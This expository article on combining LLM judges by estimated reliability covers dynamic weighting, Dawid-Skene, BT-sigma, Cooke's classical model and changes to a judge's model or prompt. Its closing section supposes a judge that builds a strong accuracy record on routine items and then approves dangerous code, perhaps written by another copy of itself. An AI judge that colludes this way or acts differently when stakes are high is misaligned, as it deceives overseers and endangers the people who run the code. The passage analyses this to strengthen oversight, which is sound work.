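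To train the predictors, the researchers needed human scores for many summaries and answers. They labelled a judge's score "good" if it fell within a set distance of the human score and "bad" otherwise. They then trained decision trees to predict the chance of a good score, with a separate set for each judge, task and quality, such as completeness or groundedness (whether the source supports the text). For a new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores in proportion to it. If the chosen judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of 4, 2 and 3, the weights are 45%, 30% and 25%, and the combined score is 3.15.

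The pool had ten judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows two of their comparisons, both for answers based on retrieved documents, and the second covers only the ASQA dataset.

| Method | Groundedness | Completeness, ASQA |
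|---|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Fixed weights from a regression | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.58 | 0.38 |

On groundedness, fixed weights gave most of the gain over a plain average, but varying the weights helped much more on ASQA. Some patterns behind the predictions are easy to understand. For example, the system rarely chose Gemini 2.0 Flash for long answers, and Gemini often gave top scores to long answers that their sources did not support.

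In the medical example, a predictor of this kind might learn that the third judge is unusually good at questions about drugs, but only the judge's own report can show that the judge has noticed this particular dosage. The predictors also transferred only partly to subjects outside their training data.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, apply a similar idea to models that debate towards a common answer. Each model keeps a memory of past debates. Before revising its answer, it retrieves similar debates and calculates how often each of the other models was right when it took a similar position, giving closer matches more weight. Suppose three retrieved positions have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first and last were right. The estimate is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2.0, or 70%. The system marks another model's answer as high confidence if the estimate is above 55% and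 low confidence if it is below 45%. Because the mark is based on past results, a model cannot raise it just by sounding sure.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to judges, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each judge gives each verdict when the provisional answer is A and when it is B, and how common each answer is.
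3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer on every item.
4. Repeat the counting and the recalculation until the probabilities stop changing. An item with a 70% chance of A counts as 0.7 of an A item and 0.3 of a B item.

Suppose three judges evaluate 100 items. They all agree on 60, judge 1 disagrees with the other two on 5, judge 2 on 10 and judge 3 on 25. Assume that A and B are equally common and that each judge errs equally often on both. Measured against the majority, the judges' accuracies are 95%, 90% and 75%. When judge 1 disagrees with the other two, they outweigh it by 3.30 to 2.94, so their answer has only a 59% chance of being right. Counting those five items as partly in judge 1's favour raises its estimated accuracy and lowers the others'. After three rounds of this, judge 1 outweighs the other two combined. The estimates settle at 98%,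 86% and 71%, and judge 1's answer has a 79% chance of being right on the five items where it disagrees with the others.

But the same votes could also arise if judges 1 and 2 were similar models with a common misconception and judge 3 were right on most of the 25 items where it disagrees with both. The calculation would still rate judge 3 the worst, because it assumes that the judges' errors are independent and so treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

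In Li's tests before recalibration, the method raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.9% on JudgeBench and from 90.2% to 92.7% on RewardBench. Weights based on labelled items did better on both benchmarks. On the correlated panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the method did worse than a majority vote. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the confusions involved the label "contradiction", which was the right answer on only 16.5% of items overall. A method that starts from the majority's answers will treat a shared error like this as accuracy.

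### Consistency as a sign of reliability

Two methods from 2026 estimate judges' reliability from their comparisons of several outputs. Both extend the formula that reward models use to turn one output's lead in score into its chance of being preferred. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the lead by a number σ, which differs from judge to judge. Its method, BT-sigma, fits the quality scores and σ values together to all the judges' probabilities. If summary A is one point better than summary B, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer A with 88% probability, while a judge with σ = 2 should prefer it with only 62%.

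A judge gets a high σ if its preferences do not fit a single ranking, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models on summaries with human ratings. The estimated reliability, 1/σ, correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself in this way and at 0.72 with how well it agreed with people.

The weighting itself added little. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

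| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 |
| One ranking fitted to all judges equally | 49.4 |
| BT-sigma | 50.5 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B), one ranking fitted | 50.4 |

Most of the gain came from fitting one consistent ranking. The best judge alone did almost as well as the weighted panel, but the researchers needed the human ratings to identify that judge.

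In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) multiply the lead by a judge's discrimination, γ, which plays the same role as 1/σ. Their version needs only the judges' choices, not their probabilities, so it also works with closed models. They ranked 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena with ten judges. The weighted ranking correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as in the human ranking, though GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was far smaller than the margin of error.

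They also show in simulations that when judges differ in reliability, ignoring the differences can make an overseer more confidently wrong as data accumulate, because the confidence intervals shrink around a biased estimate. A shared bias would have the same effect on their own method, which assumes the judges' errors are independent. They caution that γ is "not a measure of objective correctness", because it describes how sharply a judge follows the ranking the method itself estimated.

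BT-sigma can give more weight to a consistent judge that disagrees with the rest, so it does not simply reward conformity. But if most judges consistently prefer longer answers, those answers will rank higher in the final ranking. Qian and colleagues accept that, as with ensembles of reward models, only outside evidence could reveal such a bias.

One partial substitute is to experiment on the items. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses controlled changes to measure how much each judge responds to superficial features such as length, formatting and fluency. It then reduces the influence of those features and chooses weights that make the panel less sensitive to them. Compared with existing ways of combining judges, this method cut the average error of numerical scores by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy on choices by up to 5.3 percentage points. An overseer can use it against a bias that someone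 has thought of. If all the judges had missed the wrong dosage, changing the answer's length or formatting would not have revealed the error.

### Cooke's classical model

Researchers who combine human experts' estimates have long had to choose between stated precision and measured accuracy. Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, uses both but gives accuracy priority. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, 2020) describes the model's two scores. The calibration score measures how well an expert's probability intervals match the outcomes, and the information score is higher for narrower intervals.

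Both scores come from seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. In a common version, each expert gives three values for every quantity, chosen so that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below them. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate intervals would do at least this badly by chance. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

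The next table applies this to three invented experts.

| True values in each range | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 45% |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 2 | 1.24 | 55% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0004 | Under 0.1% |

The expert in the bottom row gives the narrowest intervals, but half of the true values fall outside them, so that expert has almost no influence even without a cut-off. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ more than a few-fold. Narrow intervals therefore matter only among experts who are reasonably well calibrated.

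In the earlier scoring example, weighting by stated precision gave the third judge 89% of the weight because it reported a standard deviation of 0.5, when the real figure was 3. Its 90% intervals would miss the truth about 78% of the time, so after 20 seed questions Cooke's model would give it almost no weight.

Across 45 studies, Cooke and Louis Goossens compared Cooke's method against equal weighting and against following the best expert alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison may have favoured Cooke's method in two ways. Cooke and Goossens rated each combination by the product of calibration and information, which also sets the weights. They also used the same seed questions that had set those weights, so the results do not show how well the weights would work on new questions.

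*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts, weighted them by their scores on 20 seed questions and tested the weights on 40 new questions. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Many analysts use a cut-off, a score below which an expert gets no weight, and choose the one that gives the best combined score on the seed questions. In the simulation, this put almost all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing on the new questions. Twenty seed questions were enough to reduce the influence of poor experts, but not to identify the best one reliably.

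*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weights to groups of language models, with separate weights for each subject. The weighted groups gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. A plain average was competitive when all the models were strong, but weighting had a clearer advantage when the researchers added unreliable models.

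### When a good record misleads

Labels are often scarcest where overseers most need help, because an overseer may be using a panel for work that no person can check, unlike arithmetic or short code. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes better use of limited labels by putting constraints on how often a judge can wrongly pass or fail an output. The constraints helped most when labels were scarce, but the task was to estimate a model's overall failure rate, not to decide individual items. The paper leaves for future work how to apply a judge's error rates from a task with many labels to one with few.

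A record from easy items can be as misleading as feigned confidence. Suppose the 95% judge who outweighed two 75% judges in the earlier panel earned that record on easy items, and is right on only 55% of hard ones. The panel is then right on 55% of hard items, whereas a majority vote would be right on 77%. Li found a similar problem when recalibrating panels. Curves fitted to hard items worked well on easy ones, but curves fitted to easy items gave a log loss of 0.49 on hard ones, not far below the 0.69 expected from a coin toss. The doubt about how Li coded the right answers applies to these figures too.

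Replacing or updating a judge also makes its record out of date. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes as judges on four test sets.

| Test set | Accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% |

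On LLMBar, the small model's record would give it a slightly negative weight. An overseer who switched to the large model but kept the old record would reverse the votes of a judge that is right two times out of three. On PandaLM, the same switch would hardly matter. Successive releases of another model, MiniMax M2, showed no reliable difference in accuracy on any of the sets, so an update does not always make a record useless. The overseer needs new labels to know whether the old record still applies.

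Changing a judge's prompt can matter as much as changing its model. When Zhu and colleagues altered the prompt for four judges on LLMBar, about a third of the individual verdicts changed. A track record therefore applies to the combination of model, prompt and the software that reads the verdict.

A judge could also be accurate until the stakes are high. Suppose it is right on 990 of 1,000 routine items, which gives it a weight of 4.50, enough to outvote four judges that are each 75% accurate. It then approves dangerous code, perhaps because another copy of the same model wrote it. Even if the overseer finds the error and records it, the weight falls only to 4.41, and the judge can still outvote the same four. This happens because the formula counts every item equally, however much harm an error would do. Still, a judge needs a long run of accurate work to gain that much influence, whereas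 it could state 99% confidence on its first item.

An overseer could include labelled test items that look like high-stakes cases, but this works only if the judge cannot tell them from real ones. Or it could set the weights for high-stakes decisions using only past high-stakes decisions. Few of those will have known answers. If there were ten, a judge that got them all right would receive a weight of only 2.40, about the combined weight of two judges that are each 77% accurate.
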